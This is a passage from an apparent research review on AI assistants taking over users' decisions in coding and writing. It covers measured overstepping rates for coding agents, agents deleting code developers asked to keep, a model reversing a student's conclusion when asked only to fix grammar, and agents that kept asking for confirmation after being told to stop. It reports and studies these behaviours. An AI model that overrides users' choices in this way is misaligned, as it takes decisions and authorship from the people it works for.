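| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped about 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands. The model had the same training in both, so the difference must come from what the products add, such as their instructions, tools and rules about when to stop. Qu and colleagues attribute it mainly to OpenHands asking before it continues. Asking first did not reduce task completion, although the OpenHands figures exclude runs that timed out.

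Overstepping rates also differed by model. In Claude Code, Sonnet overstepped more than twice as often as the other two models, while in Codex CLI it overstepped less than half as often as GLM-4.6. Training could explain such differences, but these models differ in their data, size and developers as well as their rewards. The rates are probably somewhat overstated, because a human reviewer rejected about a quarter of the automatically flagged violations in a sample, and all the rejected ones came from one type of scenario.

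An agent can also lose track of what the developer decided earlier. Tang and colleagues found signs of this in 4.3% of episodes. In some, the agent went back to an old interface style or deleted something the developer had asked it to keep. A longer memory or a written list of decisions might prevent such cases even if the reward stayed the same.

Habits from training data are harder to separate from habits learned from rewards. Some agents refused to use a model that the developer had named, apparently because their knowledge was out of date. Another joined its commands with syntax from Bash, a common command language, on a computer running PowerShell, which rejected them. Both look like patterns learned from existing text and code. But the researchers' label for an overriding default covers any trained habit or general best practice, whether learned through imitation or reinforcement learning.

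Even the observable causes are uncertain. The two researchers who labeled a sample of episodes agreed on the cause 65% of the time, and GPT-5.4 matched their final labels 72% of the time. Nearly two thirds of all episodes were labeled either as a failure to follow a clear instruction or as having no cause visible in the log, and both labels explain very little.

### Cursor's training against unwanted behavior

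Companies seldom describe their training rewards in enough detail to connect them with behavior in the logs. Cursor has partly described the reward for Composer 2, which depends on the code's correctness, succinctness and conformance to engineering principles. Its report says a strong agent should make only the changes a task needs. Cursor also adds rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for poor tool use, such as creating a to-do list and leaving it unfinished.

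Composer 2 was therefore not trained on success alone, so whether its users complain of overreach can't show what a pure success reward would do. A lack of complaints, for example, may be due to one of the additional rewards.

Cursor's team also watched for new behaviors during reinforcement learning and sometimes added rewards to correct them. At one point, the model started leaving long passages of its reasoning in code comments. Cursor observed this unrequested material directly during training but doesn't identify which part of the reward encouraged it.

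A further penalty discourages long runs:

C(x) = [(1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1] / [k(1 − q)]

Here x combines the tokens the agent uses with its numbers of tool calls and turns, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, values chosen here for easy arithmetic, the first 3 units of effort lower the reward by 2 points, the next 5 lower it by another 2, and the next 7 by 2 more. Extra work therefore lowers the reward most on small tasks, for example when an agent adds sixty unneeded lines around a one-line repair.

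Like a penalty on edit size, this penalty doesn't depend on whose choice the agent changes. Stopping to ask the user could increase it by adding a turn.

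## Authorship and ownership in writing with an assistant

Two good writers might open the same essay differently, one with an anecdote and the other with the argument, without either being wrong. No test can settle that choice the way a test can show whether a function works. Apart from grammar and facts, most choices in prose are matters of expression, and the best guide to them is usually what the writer wants to say and how she wants to sound.

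Developers have to bring in an outside standard to score an essay for training. *CollabLLM* compares the document with an article by someone else, and other methods have a person or a language model judge the text. Either way, the score depends on far more choices than it does in code, because any word in an essay can change it. If a judge prefers firm conclusions, the assistant scores higher by deleting a student's "perhaps", even if she wrote it because she was unsure.

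Kreminski (2024) writes in *The Dearth of the Author in AI-Supported Writing* that when a writer leaves something undecided, a chatbot like ChatGPT fills the gap with a probable choice that "a certain set of raters might also score well". The choice then reflects the raters' taste instead of the writer's.

### Ownership and the share of the text

*The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, by Draxler and colleagues, reports a study of postcards written with an assistant. According to a summary in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025), people felt little ownership of messages the assistant had written entirely, but they were willing to accept lower pay in exchange for the help. Dhillon and colleagues then compared different levels of help. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* summarizes this line of work as showing that suggesting whole paragraphs may improve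 a text but lowers the writer's sense of ownership.

Other studies suggest ways to limit the loss of ownership. People felt more ownership when they worked suggestions into the text by hand than when the software inserted them. Writing longer prompts also helped, as did a tool that tracked which passages came from the AI.

In *Who Owns the Text?*, 176 people each wrote three texts of at least 200 words. They wrote a business email without AI, a project proposal with an assistant that suggested the next sentence, and a cover letter with similar suggestions from "Emma", a coach for style and tone. The assistant offered one sentence at a time, only on request, and the writer had to accept it before it was added to the text. For a randomly chosen half of the participants, the assistant also imitated their style, based on a writing sample.

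Participants rated their ownership of each text, their responsibility for it, and their personal and emotional connection to it. The average of these four ratings is the ownership score.

| Measure | Proposal, compared with unaided email | Cover letter, compared with unaided email | Imitated style, compared with no imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership (1 to 7) | −1.03 | −0.85 | +0.43 |
| Effort (1 to 7) | −0.88 | −0.91 | +0.05 |
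| Quality (1 to 7) | −0.28 | −0.18 | −0.01 |
| Share of text from the AI | +31 points | +28 points | +5 points |

Writers' sense of ownership and their effort each fell by roughly one point. Part of the drop in ownership may be unrelated to AI, because each kind of help went with a different kind of text. People might feel less attached to a project proposal than to an email even if they wrote both alone. The comparison in the last column avoids this problem because both groups wrote the same three texts, although only one group had to hand in a writing sample first.

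None of this was takeover. The writers requested every suggestion and chose which ones to keep, yet their sense of ownership still fell.

A writer's sense of ownership can also rise without any gain in authorship. When the assistant imitated writers' styles, they used more of its text and felt more strongly that the result was theirs. Without a sample to imitate, the assistant tended to offer stock phrases such as "innovative mindset", and its text sometimes sounded more confident than the sentences around it. Imitation made these differences harder to notice. A developer who rewarded an assistant for high ownership ratings might get one that imitates writers better but leaves them no more of the choices than before.

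In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o-mini and let them decide how much to use it. Twelve of the 55 refused to let it generate any of the essay. Another 16 used it lightly, mostly for information or advice, and 27 had it write much of the text.

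Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice than people without AI did. The reported test statistics correspond to gaps of about 0.5 standard deviations for creativity and 1.4 for voice. Light users and those who refused to use the AI gave ratings similar to those of people without it. Access was assigned at random, but participants chose how much to use the AI, so some of the difference may reflect who chose to use it heavily. Self-selection is unlikely to explain all of the very large gap in voice, since people have an obvious reason to find less of their own voice in sentences they didn't write.

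The heavy users were about as satisfied with their essays as everyone else, so a training score based on satisfaction at the end of the conversation would not have reflected the loss of voice.

### Changes in what writers say

The heavy users' essays were also 68.9% more likely to stay neutral on money and happiness than essays by people without AI. This is a relative increase, so if 30 in 100 unaided essays were neutral, about 51 in 100 of the heavy users' essays would be. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that such essays don't convey what their writers think. This may be right, but people with no firm view could also have been more willing to leave the essay to the model.

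Abdulhai and colleagues' second experiment avoids this problem by starting from finished drafts. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote essays for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their essays. The researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. They could then compare the models' revisions with each student's own.

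One student had concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for these cars. Claude Haiku, told to correct only the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It also deleted "perhaps" and added that the country should wait until it could introduce the cars efficiently. The new version reverses the student's comparison and no longer makes much sense, because the benefits now outweigh the drawbacks but the country still isn't ready.

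This is a plain case of takeover. The student's own work showed what she had decided, and the instruction did not call for the model to change it. As with the shop owner's rule about free shipping, the number of changed words is a poor measure of the damage.

The experts' comments invited some of the changes in the experiment. They covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so a model told to correct grammar also received notes about content. But it is hard to imagine a comment that asked for this reversal, and emotional language shifted even more when the models worked without the comments.

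The changes in vocabulary were also large. Abdulhai and colleagues measured them with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two texts use the same words equally often and rises as their word frequencies differ more. The students' own revisions mostly fell between 0.2 and 0.3. For general revisions, Claude Haiku's texts averaged 0.476, and GPT-5-mini's texts were nearly three times as far from the draft as the students' revisions.

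A request for general improvement gives a model some license to rewrite, but even when asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and used 40% to 87% more adjectives. The students seldom changed any part of speech by more than 5%. Many of the pronouns the models cut were first-person, and along with them the models cut anecdotes and personal experience that some students had based their arguments on.

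The models' revisions also made the essays more alike. The researchers converted each essay to a list of numbers and used these to plot it on a map where essays with similar content lie close together. The students' own revisions moved their essays short distances in many directions. All three models moved the essays further, in roughly the same direction, into an area where no student's essay had been. On this topic, they moved toward support for self-driving cars.

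Writers may not notice when an assistant influences them. *Reactive Writers* (2026) combines interviews with 19 people and an analysis of 1,291 sessions of writing with AI. Writers spent much of their effort reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them, often before they had finished working out their own ideas. They then built on opinions the AI had suggested, but still felt in full control because they could always edit the final text.

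Writers in *Making the Write Connections* (2025) found current AI too independent and wanted control over the final decision, which is a common request. But the right to reject a sentence mainly protects a view the writer already holds. It does much less to protect one she would have reached by herself later.

People who let an assistant choose the wording can also end up letting it make a judgment. Abdulhai and colleagues examined about 18,000 reviews of papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2026. Each paper had one review that detection software classified as written by a person and one that it classified as generated. The generated reviews gave scores a full point higher on average and put less weight on clarity and significance. The model may not account for the whole difference, because reviewers who let a model write for them may be more lenient. The model also didn't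 take the work from these reviewers, who delegated it against the conference's rules. But an editor who reads such a review expects a scientist's opinion of the paper and may be getting the model's instead.

### Training as a possible cause

Models from three companies shifted the students' essays in the same direction. The companies may have rewarded similar things in training, but the models had also learned from much of the same text before that stage.

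An older experiment, which Kreminski cites as evidence that AI tools make different people's writing more alike, comes closer to separating these explanations. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), Padmakumar and He compared a base model, which had only learned to continue text, with a model further tuned on human feedback. Essays became more alike with the tuned model but not with the base model.

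This suggests that the later training contributed, not just the text both models were first trained on. It doesn't isolate the effect of a terminal success reward, because tuning on feedback usually also includes imitation of good answers, and the reward usually goes to single replies, not to the artifact at the end of a conversation. Similar essays also don't prove takeover, since every writer might have been happy with the suggestions she accepted.

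None of the more recent experiments fills this gap. Abdulhai and colleagues varied the models and the instructions but not the reward, and *Who Owns the Text?* used GPT-4o throughout. In a study of 201 people, *CollabLLM* compared a trained assistant with its original version, but not on ownership. Few writing studies of any kind compare assistants that differ only in their training reward, so the evidence that assistants override writers is much better than the evidence about why they do it.

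### The dearth of the author

Kreminski treats writing as a series of decisions. Writing 1,500 words takes at least about 1,500 decisions, because the author chooses nearly every word as well as the characters, evidence, order and tone. Until recently, nobody could make a text longer without deciding what to add. With an AI tool, a person can make a handful of decisions and receive pages. Kreminski calls the result the "dearth of the author", meaning that the text contains few human decisions for its length, so each passage reflects very little of the author's intent.

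Suppose someone asks an assistant to write the opening of a story about a woman who returns to her childhood home. It might reply with this:

> The key still stuck in the lock. Nora leaned on the door until it gave, and the hallway smelled of dust and old paper. Her father's coat hung where he had left it. She had told her brother she would stay an hour. Upstairs, a drawer slid shut.

The user decided that this would be a story, that it would be about a woman, and that she would come home. The passage has 48 words, so by Kreminski's rough count the user made about one in sixteen of the decisions. The user did not decide that the father would be gone, that there would be a brother, or that Nora would want to leave quickly. The last sentence of the passage suggests an intruder or a ghost, which settles the genre. A reader will take the drawer as a signal from the author, but the user meant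 nothing by it.

The idea holds up well on this passage, but counting decisions is crude. Changing "hallway" to "hall" counts as much as removing the drawer, even though the latter would turn a mystery into a quiet story about grief. The count also depends on facts that aren't in the text. If the user had rejected nine other openings and kept this one because of the drawer, the suspense would be her decision, although the 48 words would be the same. Kreminski makes a related point about artists who discard dozens of AI outputs and are then baffled when people call their work soulless.

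The user in this example delegated the opening and may be delighted with it, so the dearth is not in itself takeover. If she had asked for a comedy, or had already drafted a first paragraph with a living father in it, the same passage would have overridden her choice.

Kreminski also uses the idea to explain why people feel little ownership of AI-assisted text, arguing that the more decisions they hand over, the less the text seems theirs. The results on imitated style in *Who Owns the Text?* don't fully fit this explanation, because people accepted more of the AI's sentences yet felt more ownership. Ownership seems to depend on how familiar a sentence sounds as well as who chose it.

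Inexperienced writers may be the most exposed to task takeover, because they may treat the machine as an authority and let it decide more, where an experienced writer would recognize a cliché and throw it out. Kreminski suggests tools that instead prompt the author to make more decisions than she would have made alone. In the story about Nora, an assistant could ask what happened to the father before writing anything. Tools that offer an outline or a criticism instead of finished prose also leave the writer with more to decide.

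### Copyright in assisted writing

When an assistant takes over the writing, the user can end up with a text that she can't fully protect under American copyright law, because protection depends on who made the expressive choices. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) concludes that using AI to assist human creativity doesn't affect protection. Copyright covers the human author's original expression even when the work also contains AI-generated material, but it doesn't cover the AI-generated material itself if a person had too little control over the expression. The office found that prompts alone did not give enough control with the technology generally available at the time.

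For cases between these, the office says that uses "where an AI system makes expressive choices require further analysis", according to Writer Beware's *Generative AI and Copyrightability* (2025). A person can also get protection by changing AI-generated material enough, as Barry Sookman's *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI* (2025) explains. A creative arrangement of the material can be protected too. The office registered a comic book's text and the arrangement of its pictures, but not the pictures, which the author had generated with the image tool Midjourney.

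Court rulings so far have not settled how much a person must contribute to count as the author of a work made with AI. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted, but the applicant had named a machine as the author, so the court did not have to decide how much human contribution is enough. The Supreme Court declined to review the ruling in March 2026, as Mills (2026) reports in *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*.

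A second lawsuit deals with that question more directly. Jason Allen entered at least 624 prompts into Midjourney before he accepted an image, which he then retouched. The Copyright Office refused to register the result because he would not exclude the generated part from his claim. According to Artificial Inventor's *Allen v Perlmutter*, he asked a court to overturn the refusal in August 2025. He argues that the picture reflects his conception and that an artist may adopt an outcome he did not fully control.

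The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that a person who supplies ideas and approves the result is like a collector who commissions a painting, however much effort the person puts in. Its example from writing is a request for a poem about copyright in the style of Shakespeare, where the model determines the rhymes, the structure and the words of every line. But someone who specifies the expression in detail and leaves only mechanical transcription to others can still be the author without doing the physical work.

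These are one side's arguments in a lawsuit, not a ruling. The office also notes that the case doesn't concern newer image tools that let a person revise a picture step by step in plain English. Allen could only accept or reject each image as a whole. A writer who works through a chapter with a chatbot, sentence by sentence, has more control than Allen did and probably a stronger claim to authorship.

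Suppose a travel writer drafts an article and asks an assistant to correct the grammar. The assistant keeps her route and facts but replaces nearly all of her sentences, and she publishes the new version without comparing the two. Copyright has protected her draft since she wrote it, but in the published article it probably covers only the parts where her own expression is still recognizable, because it doesn't protect facts or ideas. If another website copied the assistant's sentences, she might have no claim against it.

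The travel writer would be in the same position if she had asked for the rewrite. Copyright depends on who produced the expression, whether or not the user consented, so it treats delegation and takeover alike. But a user who delegates can weigh losing copyright protection beforehand, while the travel writer may discover the loss only when she tries to register the article. She has to exclude any AI-generated text that is more than trivial, and she may no longer know which sentences are hers.

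Companies that use AI to write software face the same uncertainty, and Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that they have started to document what their engineers contribute. A writer can do much the same by keeping her drafts.

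## Telling takeover from wanted delegation

The travel writer in the copyright example had not agreed to have her sentences replaced, but other users often agree to such changes, and they can have good reasons.

Many people just want the finished thing. For *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) asked developers how they would like to work with agents. One, who had been coding for almost 30 years, wanted never to "write a single line again". Another dreamed of "0% collab 100% divide". Questions are a burden to people like this. A third developer complained about agents that "ask questions the repository could answer". In the session logs described earlier, some agents kept asking for confirmation after developers told them to stop.

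A user's participation can also make the artifact worse. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that working together tends to improve results when the person is better at the task than the AI, but often worsens them when the AI is better. As assistants improve, they will be better than the user at more tasks.

Another objection is based on consent. Someone who asks for a complete cover letter has decided that the assistant will write it. An assistant that makes her draft the opening or choose between three tones disregards that decision, much as an assistant that rewrites her finished letter disregards the decisions she made in it.

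This objection is correct, so making users do more can't be the remedy for takeover. The right remedy depends on how much control people want and whether an assistant can tell.

### The Human Agency Scale in 250,000 conversations

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 249,834 conversations from Anthropic's Claude.ai in April and May 2026. A language model placed each conversation on the Human Agency Scale, which has five levels of human involvement in a task.

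| Level | Meaning | Definition given to the model |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | AI acts alone | The AI handles the task entirely on its own |
| H2 | Minimal human input | The AI needs minimal input for the best performance |
| H3 | Equal partnership | The two together do better than either alone |
| H4 | Human leads, AI assists | The AI requires human input to complete the task |
| H5 | Complete human involvement | The AI cannot function without continuous human involvement |

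About 72% of the conversations were at H4 and 18.2% at H1 or H2, leaving roughly 10% for H3 and H5 combined. Shao, Zhao and colleagues conclude that most users direct the AI and keep ownership of the work.

Under the definitions, a conversation counts as H4 if the AI needed the person's input, whether or not the person wanted to lead, so the 72% is not the share of people who wanted control. Someone with a broken printer has to report which light is blinking, even if she wants no other part in the repair. Only 4.2% of conversations about fixing consumer hardware and 4.9% of those about personal medical guidance were at H1 or H2, probably in large part because the assistant can't see the hardware or the symptoms.

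The study also found that users asked for the whole result at once, instead of breaking up the work, in 41% of conversations. But they used the result unchanged in only 21% of the conversations with the lowest stakes and 13% of those with the highest. The most common response was to rework it substantially, so many people apparently ask for a complete result and then find they want it to be different.

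The type of task affects these figures but doesn't determine how much control a person keeps. The share of conversations at H1 or H2 was 58.7% for creating presentations, 53.3% for converting documents between formats and 42.9% for creating spreadsheets. Even for presentations, about two in five conversations had more human involvement. Shao and colleagues found a similar spread in nearly every category and infer that users decide in each conversation how much control to keep.

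Some of the spread may arise because "presentation" covers both the slides for a weekly meeting and a pitch that a founder has worked on for months. Labeling errors could also contribute, since the researchers refined each measure on just ten conversations until the model's labels matched their own. Either way, knowing that someone wants slides isn't enough for an assistant to tell how much of the work she wants to do herself. The study excludes Claude Code and Anthropic's other agents, where people may hand over more of the work.

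### Agents that lead and people who take part

A user who wants less work may still want a say in the result. An agent can provide both by running the task and consulting her on particular points. *Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 32 people. Half planned trips, and the other half wrote story outlines. Each person did two 15-minute tasks. In one, they directed an ordinary chatbot. In the other, an agent divided up the work, tracked it and called on them for preferences, ideas or permission. Both systems used GPT-4o.

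Participants had first answered a questionnaire that covered, among other things, how they liked to divide decisions with an AI. The leading agent received the answers as a profile. One sample profile describes a traveler who delegates most decisions but makes the major ones herself.

| Measure | Person directs | Agent leads |
|---|---|---|
| Trips: accuracy | 72.7% | 86.7% |
| Stories: score from a language model | 58.6 | 68.4 |
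| Stories: win rate with human raters | 37% | 61% |
| Stories: mental effort | 87.9 | 70.6 |

Mental effort also fell in trip planning, but not significantly. The results suggest that people can give up managing the work and get a better result for less effort. Some of the gain may have come from the agent's manner, because the agent, unlike the chatbot, was also instructed to encourage people, show empathy and guide them step by step.

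The evidence on authorship is much thinner. Tang, Peng and colleagues say the arrangement preserved people's sense of authorship, but they base this on interviews and report no ratings of it. Some participants felt "carried along" by the agent's guidance. They were also developing premises the researchers had given them, so they had little of their own to lose.

*HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of human participation, using simulated people and levels based on the Human Agency Scale. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 39.1% of coding tasks when it worked alone, 52.2% in an equal partnership and 63.5% when the simulated person took the lead. In research tasks, the corresponding figures were 13.3%, 66.7% and 70.0%. "Taking the lead" meant only that the simulated person volunteered relevant information at a fixed point.

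The extra participation didn't always help. Human leadership solved 27 tasks that the partnership hadn't, but failed on 13 that the partnership had solved. Wu and colleagues attribute these losses to input that came too early, repeated what the agent already had or distracted it. The weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B, gained almost nothing from a partner. All the models in the study are old by now, and stronger ones may need less help.

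An agent can know exactly what a person wants and still need her permission to act. One result about permission depends less on the strength of the model. In 35 tasks, the agent needed a person's approval before taking certain actions. Agents that could only ask about missing information avoided acting without approval in 51% of these tasks, and agents that could only receive feedback on their work did so in 54%. Agents that could request approval never acted without it in any of the 35 tasks.

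### Handing off and stepping in

A person's wish for control can change while the agent is working. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 12 professional designers build web pages with an agent on a shared canvas, then reviewed the recordings with them. The researchers analyzed 255 turns, each made up of a request and the agent's work on it. A turn could include several kinds of behavior.

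The designers left the agent alone for at least part of 69% of turns and watched it in 70%. They worked alongside it in 34%, gave it new instructions in 27% and stopped it in 7%. Only 30% of turns were hands-off from start to finish.

Designers stepped in because the work was poor (15% of turns), because the agent had misread the task (11%), or because they had thought of a new task for it (15%). They also stepped in to see or use results sooner (15%), to refine details (10%), or because the unfinished work had given them an idea (4%). Only the first two reasons are complaints about the agent, so designers would still have reasons to step in if the agent were better. Some preferences formed only after the designer saw some of the work, so no instruction at the start could have included them.

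The designers' responses depended on whether they knew what the agent could do, how important their own work was at that moment, whether showing was easier than explaining, and what they expected the agent to do with a correction. Designers who didn't yet know its abilities tended to keep watching even when they had a reason to step in. Four sometimes let a problem pass because they were busy and correcting the agent felt like a burden. In an earlier study, a version of the agent sometimes reversed people's edits, and designers who had experienced this stopped intervening. A user's silence is therefore weak evidence of consent, and an agent that overrides people may make them less likely to object.

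### The final say and what people pay for it

Developers draw a fairly consistent line between deciding and doing. Ververs and colleagues asked 171 users of coding agents who should do each of 19 tasks. In this selection, "human" and "agent" include both "mainly" and "alone" answers.

| Task | Human | Both equally | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging that a change is ready to ship | 86% | 8% | 6% |
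| Deciding what a task must achieve | 83% | 9% | 8% |
| Deciding when and why to clean up code | 74% | 17% | 9% |
| Removing small imperfections near the end | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Carrying out the cleanup | 8% | 14% | 78% |
| Building throwaway prototypes | 4% | 12% | 84% |

Most of the developers surveyed would let an agent clean up their code but want to decide whether it needs cleaning. An agent that tidies a file while fixing a bug makes that decision for them. The sample isn't representative, since the researchers recruited through their own contacts and LinkedIn groups and most respondents work in Germany, but answers from Germany and elsewhere were similar.

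Whether users want to delegate also depends on the task. About a third of agent users preferred close collaboration to a division of labor when the task was familiar and the result was easy to check. The share was 78% when the task was unfamiliar, had subtle requirements, and produced something they would have to maintain.

Having the final say means little to someone who can't judge what she is approving. One respondent wrote, "I always have the final say," but another developer feared ending up signing "a contract where the machine says it works".

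Developers might want the final say because they answer for mistakes, which nearly all of them accept, or because they value deciding for its own sake. Two experiments in economics separate the value of deciding from the value of its results. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), Bartling, Fehr and Herz let people either keep a decision or delegate it to another participant. They found the point at which each person was indifferent between keeping and delegating, then measured how much that person valued the same gambles when no decision was involved. The gamble that came with delegating was worth about 17% more on average, so people were willing to give up roughly that much to keep the decision.

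In *The Control Premium* (2014), Owens, Grossman and Fackler had people bet on either their own or a partner's answer to a quiz question. By the participants' own estimates of who would be right, betting on themselves would have maximized expected earnings in 56.4% of cases, but they bet on themselves in 64.9%. The average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of expected earnings to stay in control.

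If these premiums carried over, they would be too small to justify keeping every decision. Suppose an assistant's choice succeeds 90% of the time. A person with a premium of 8% to 15% would keep the decision only if her own choice would succeed at least 77% to 83% of the time.

The figures may not apply directly to AI assistants, because the experiments involved small sums and human partners. Participants kept control just by picking an option, whereas writing one's own essay can take all evening, and that extra work could make people less willing to keep control. But no participant was making something that would carry their name, and a novelist may value her choices far more than a participant values a bet. The experiments still show that a person can reasonably want to decide even when someone else would decide better, so a higher test score doesn't prove that the person wanted the override.

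### Signs of consent

An assistant can't see which parts of a task a user wants to do herself, but it can consider what she has said, what she has already made, what is at stake and whether the choice can be undone.

The user's own words are the most direct sign of whether they wanted to delegate. A user who says "You choose", or selects "no preference" when the assistant offers options, consents to the assistant making that choice. People can also state their wishes in advance, as participants did in the *Human Tool* study. A request for the whole artifact is weaker evidence that the user wanted to delegate any particular choice, because people often ask for everything at once and then rework the result.

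A user's work on a task shows decisions that she may never mention. Son and colleagues suggest how an agent could interpret her actions during shared work. If she finishes a pending part herself, the agent should remove that part from its plan. If she copies an unfinished page to develop separately, the agent should leave her copy alone and continue with the original. An edit to one button is harder to interpret, because she may want only that button changed or may be showing how all of them should look.

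Higher stakes call for clearer consent, but common measures of stakes leave out some of what matters to users. Shao and colleagues rated tasks by how hard the outcome is to reverse, how many people it affects and how much harm an error could do. Academic coursework had the lowest average rating of their nine subject areas, which makes sense if the danger is a wrong answer. But if a student needs to learn how to build an argument, having an assistant build it could defeat the purpose of the assignment, even if the essay is excellent.

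An assistant needs less explicit consent for a choice the user can easily undo, which may be one reason developers so readily hand over throwaway prototypes. But the user has to notice the choice to undo it, and a writer may not notice that the assistant deleted a "perhaps" from her draft, even though she could easily restore it.

These signs can be combined in a rough rule. Let p be the chance that the user would object to a choice, L the cost to her if the assistant gets it wrong, and c the cost of asking. A question is worth asking when

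p × L > c

The user's words and existing work mostly affect p, while the stakes and the difficulty of undoing the choice affect L. A request not to be disturbed raises c. If the user has said no, the rule doesn't give the assistant permission, however small L is.

The signs conflict when a man pastes in a draft of a wedding speech and writes, "Make it good, change whatever you like," but half the draft is a rambling story about a fishing trip with the groom. His words allow the assistant to cut the story, but its length suggests that he cares about it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that he would mind losing it, and that working it back into the new speech would take ten minutes. Cutting it without asking would then lose him three minutes on average, so a question that takes him one minute is worthwhile.

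A better option is to tighten the story, keep it and mention that the speech would also work without it. He can read that in a few seconds and cut the story if he agrees. When he wrote "whatever you like", he was probably thinking of the wording, and it is doubtful that he knowingly handed over the decision about the story. Still, reasonable people could call that delegation, so an assistant that removed the story would have a fair defense.

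In the second case, a shop owner asks an agent to move her customer records to a new system and adds, "Don't ask me anything, I'm in meetings all day." The new system has no place for ten years of handwritten notes about customers, and the move will erase the old database. Her instruction is explicit, but the loss would be permanent. Even if the chance that she needs the notes is only 2%, and replacing them would take 200 hours, the expected loss is four hours, far more time than an interruption would take.

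The agent can usually follow her instruction and keep the notes by saving them to a separate file, finishing the move and telling her where they are. If it can't save them, it should complete everything else and leave the old database in place until she is free. Her instruction covered interruptions, and nothing in it suggests she knew about the notes. If she had written, "Drop the old notes, I know we can't get them back," she would have consented to this loss, and asking again would disregard her decision.

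## Training an assistant to stop where the user has a choice to make

An assistant that follows the rough rule for consent has to judge each choice separately. Training could instead give it a general habit of leaving choices to the user. To do this, some researchers keep the reward for success and add a second term for the user's decisions. Others replace the artifact's score with a different objective, such as how much influence the user has over what happens next.

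### Empowerment as mutual information

Empowerment is a measure of how much a person's own actions influence what happens next. Researchers usually define it as the mutual information between the person's action A and a later state S:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H stands for entropy, the average uncertainty about something, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. H(S) is the uncertainty about the later state before the person's action is known, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains afterward.

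Suppose a user is equally likely to ask for a table or a chart. If the assistant always makes what she asks for, her request removes all 1 bit of uncertainty about the result, so her empowerment is 1 bit. If it makes a table whatever she says, her request has no effect and her empowerment is 0. If it follows her request nine times in ten and makes the other format otherwise, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and her empowerment is 0.53 bits, so overriding one request in ten removes nearly half of her empowerment.

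Unlike a terminal success reward, this measure can differ between two conversations that end with the same table, because it also depends on what would have happened if she had asked for a chart. It doesn't account for the table's quality or how much a choice matters to her, so a choice between two variable names can count as much as a choice between two designs.

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) trained assistants to increase a person's empowerment, defined as the highest mutual information that any pattern of actions could produce. This depends on what the person could do, not on what she is likely to do. In one experiment, 20 people tried to land a simulated spacecraft with a copilot that could not see the landing site. Participants succeeded 17% of the time when the copilot's training rewarded only success, and 33% when the reward also included a rough estimate of empowerment.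 But when empowerment had too much weight, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, which keeps the craft easy to control even though a pilot usually wants to land.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) proposed "effective empowerment", which uses the person's actual behavior. If a user asks for a table nine times in ten and the assistant always complies, her effective empowerment is 0.47 bits, although the maximum in that situation is 1 bit. Effective empowerment is easier to estimate because it needs only samples of what people do, but it gives little weight to options people seldom choose.

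They also proved that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment sets a minimum for the average reward the person achieves. The proof assumes that people's goals are spread evenly over all possible states and that every state can be reached. The first assumption fits programmers poorly, because their goals concentrate on the tiny share of programs that work. The experiments used simulated people.

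Myers and colleagues point out that empowerment can conflict with what a person wants. Having a child leaves a family with fewer options for vacations, but nobody would want an assistant to keep people from having children. A writer who settles on an ending gives up the others, so an assistant that maximized her options might keep her from ever choosing one.

Another difficulty is deciding whose empowerment to increase. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) introduces simulated grid worlds for measuring how an assistant disempowers a bystander by helping someone else. In a shared software project, the bystander could be a colleague whose file the assistant edits.

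### The Empower method

Ellis and colleagues adapted effective empowerment to code completion. Their method, Empower, needs no tests, ratings or conversations with users, only finished programs:

1. Take a program and choose a random point in it. Treat everything before that point as what the user has typed.
2. Have a language model estimate the probability of the program's next token, then of its next two tokens together, and so on.
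3. Find the longest continuation that is still predictable enough.
4. Train the assistant to produce that continuation and then stop.

The formula for the length of the continuation is:

i* = max { i : −log₂ π̂(next i tokens | text so far) < η }

Here π̂ is the language model's probability estimate. The negative logarithm is 0 for text certain to come next and grows as the text becomes less likely. The threshold η limits how unlikely a continuation can be, and a continuation is within the limit if its total probability is above 2^(−η).

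Suppose a program removes duplicate customer records, and the chosen point comes just after "for record in". The table shows invented probabilities for the next seven tokens.

| Next token | Its probability | Probability of all tokens so far | Surprise so far (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| records | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| : | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| (new line) | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| key | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
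| = | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| record | 0.90 | 0.48 | 1.05 |
| .email | 0.30 | 0.14 | 2.79 |

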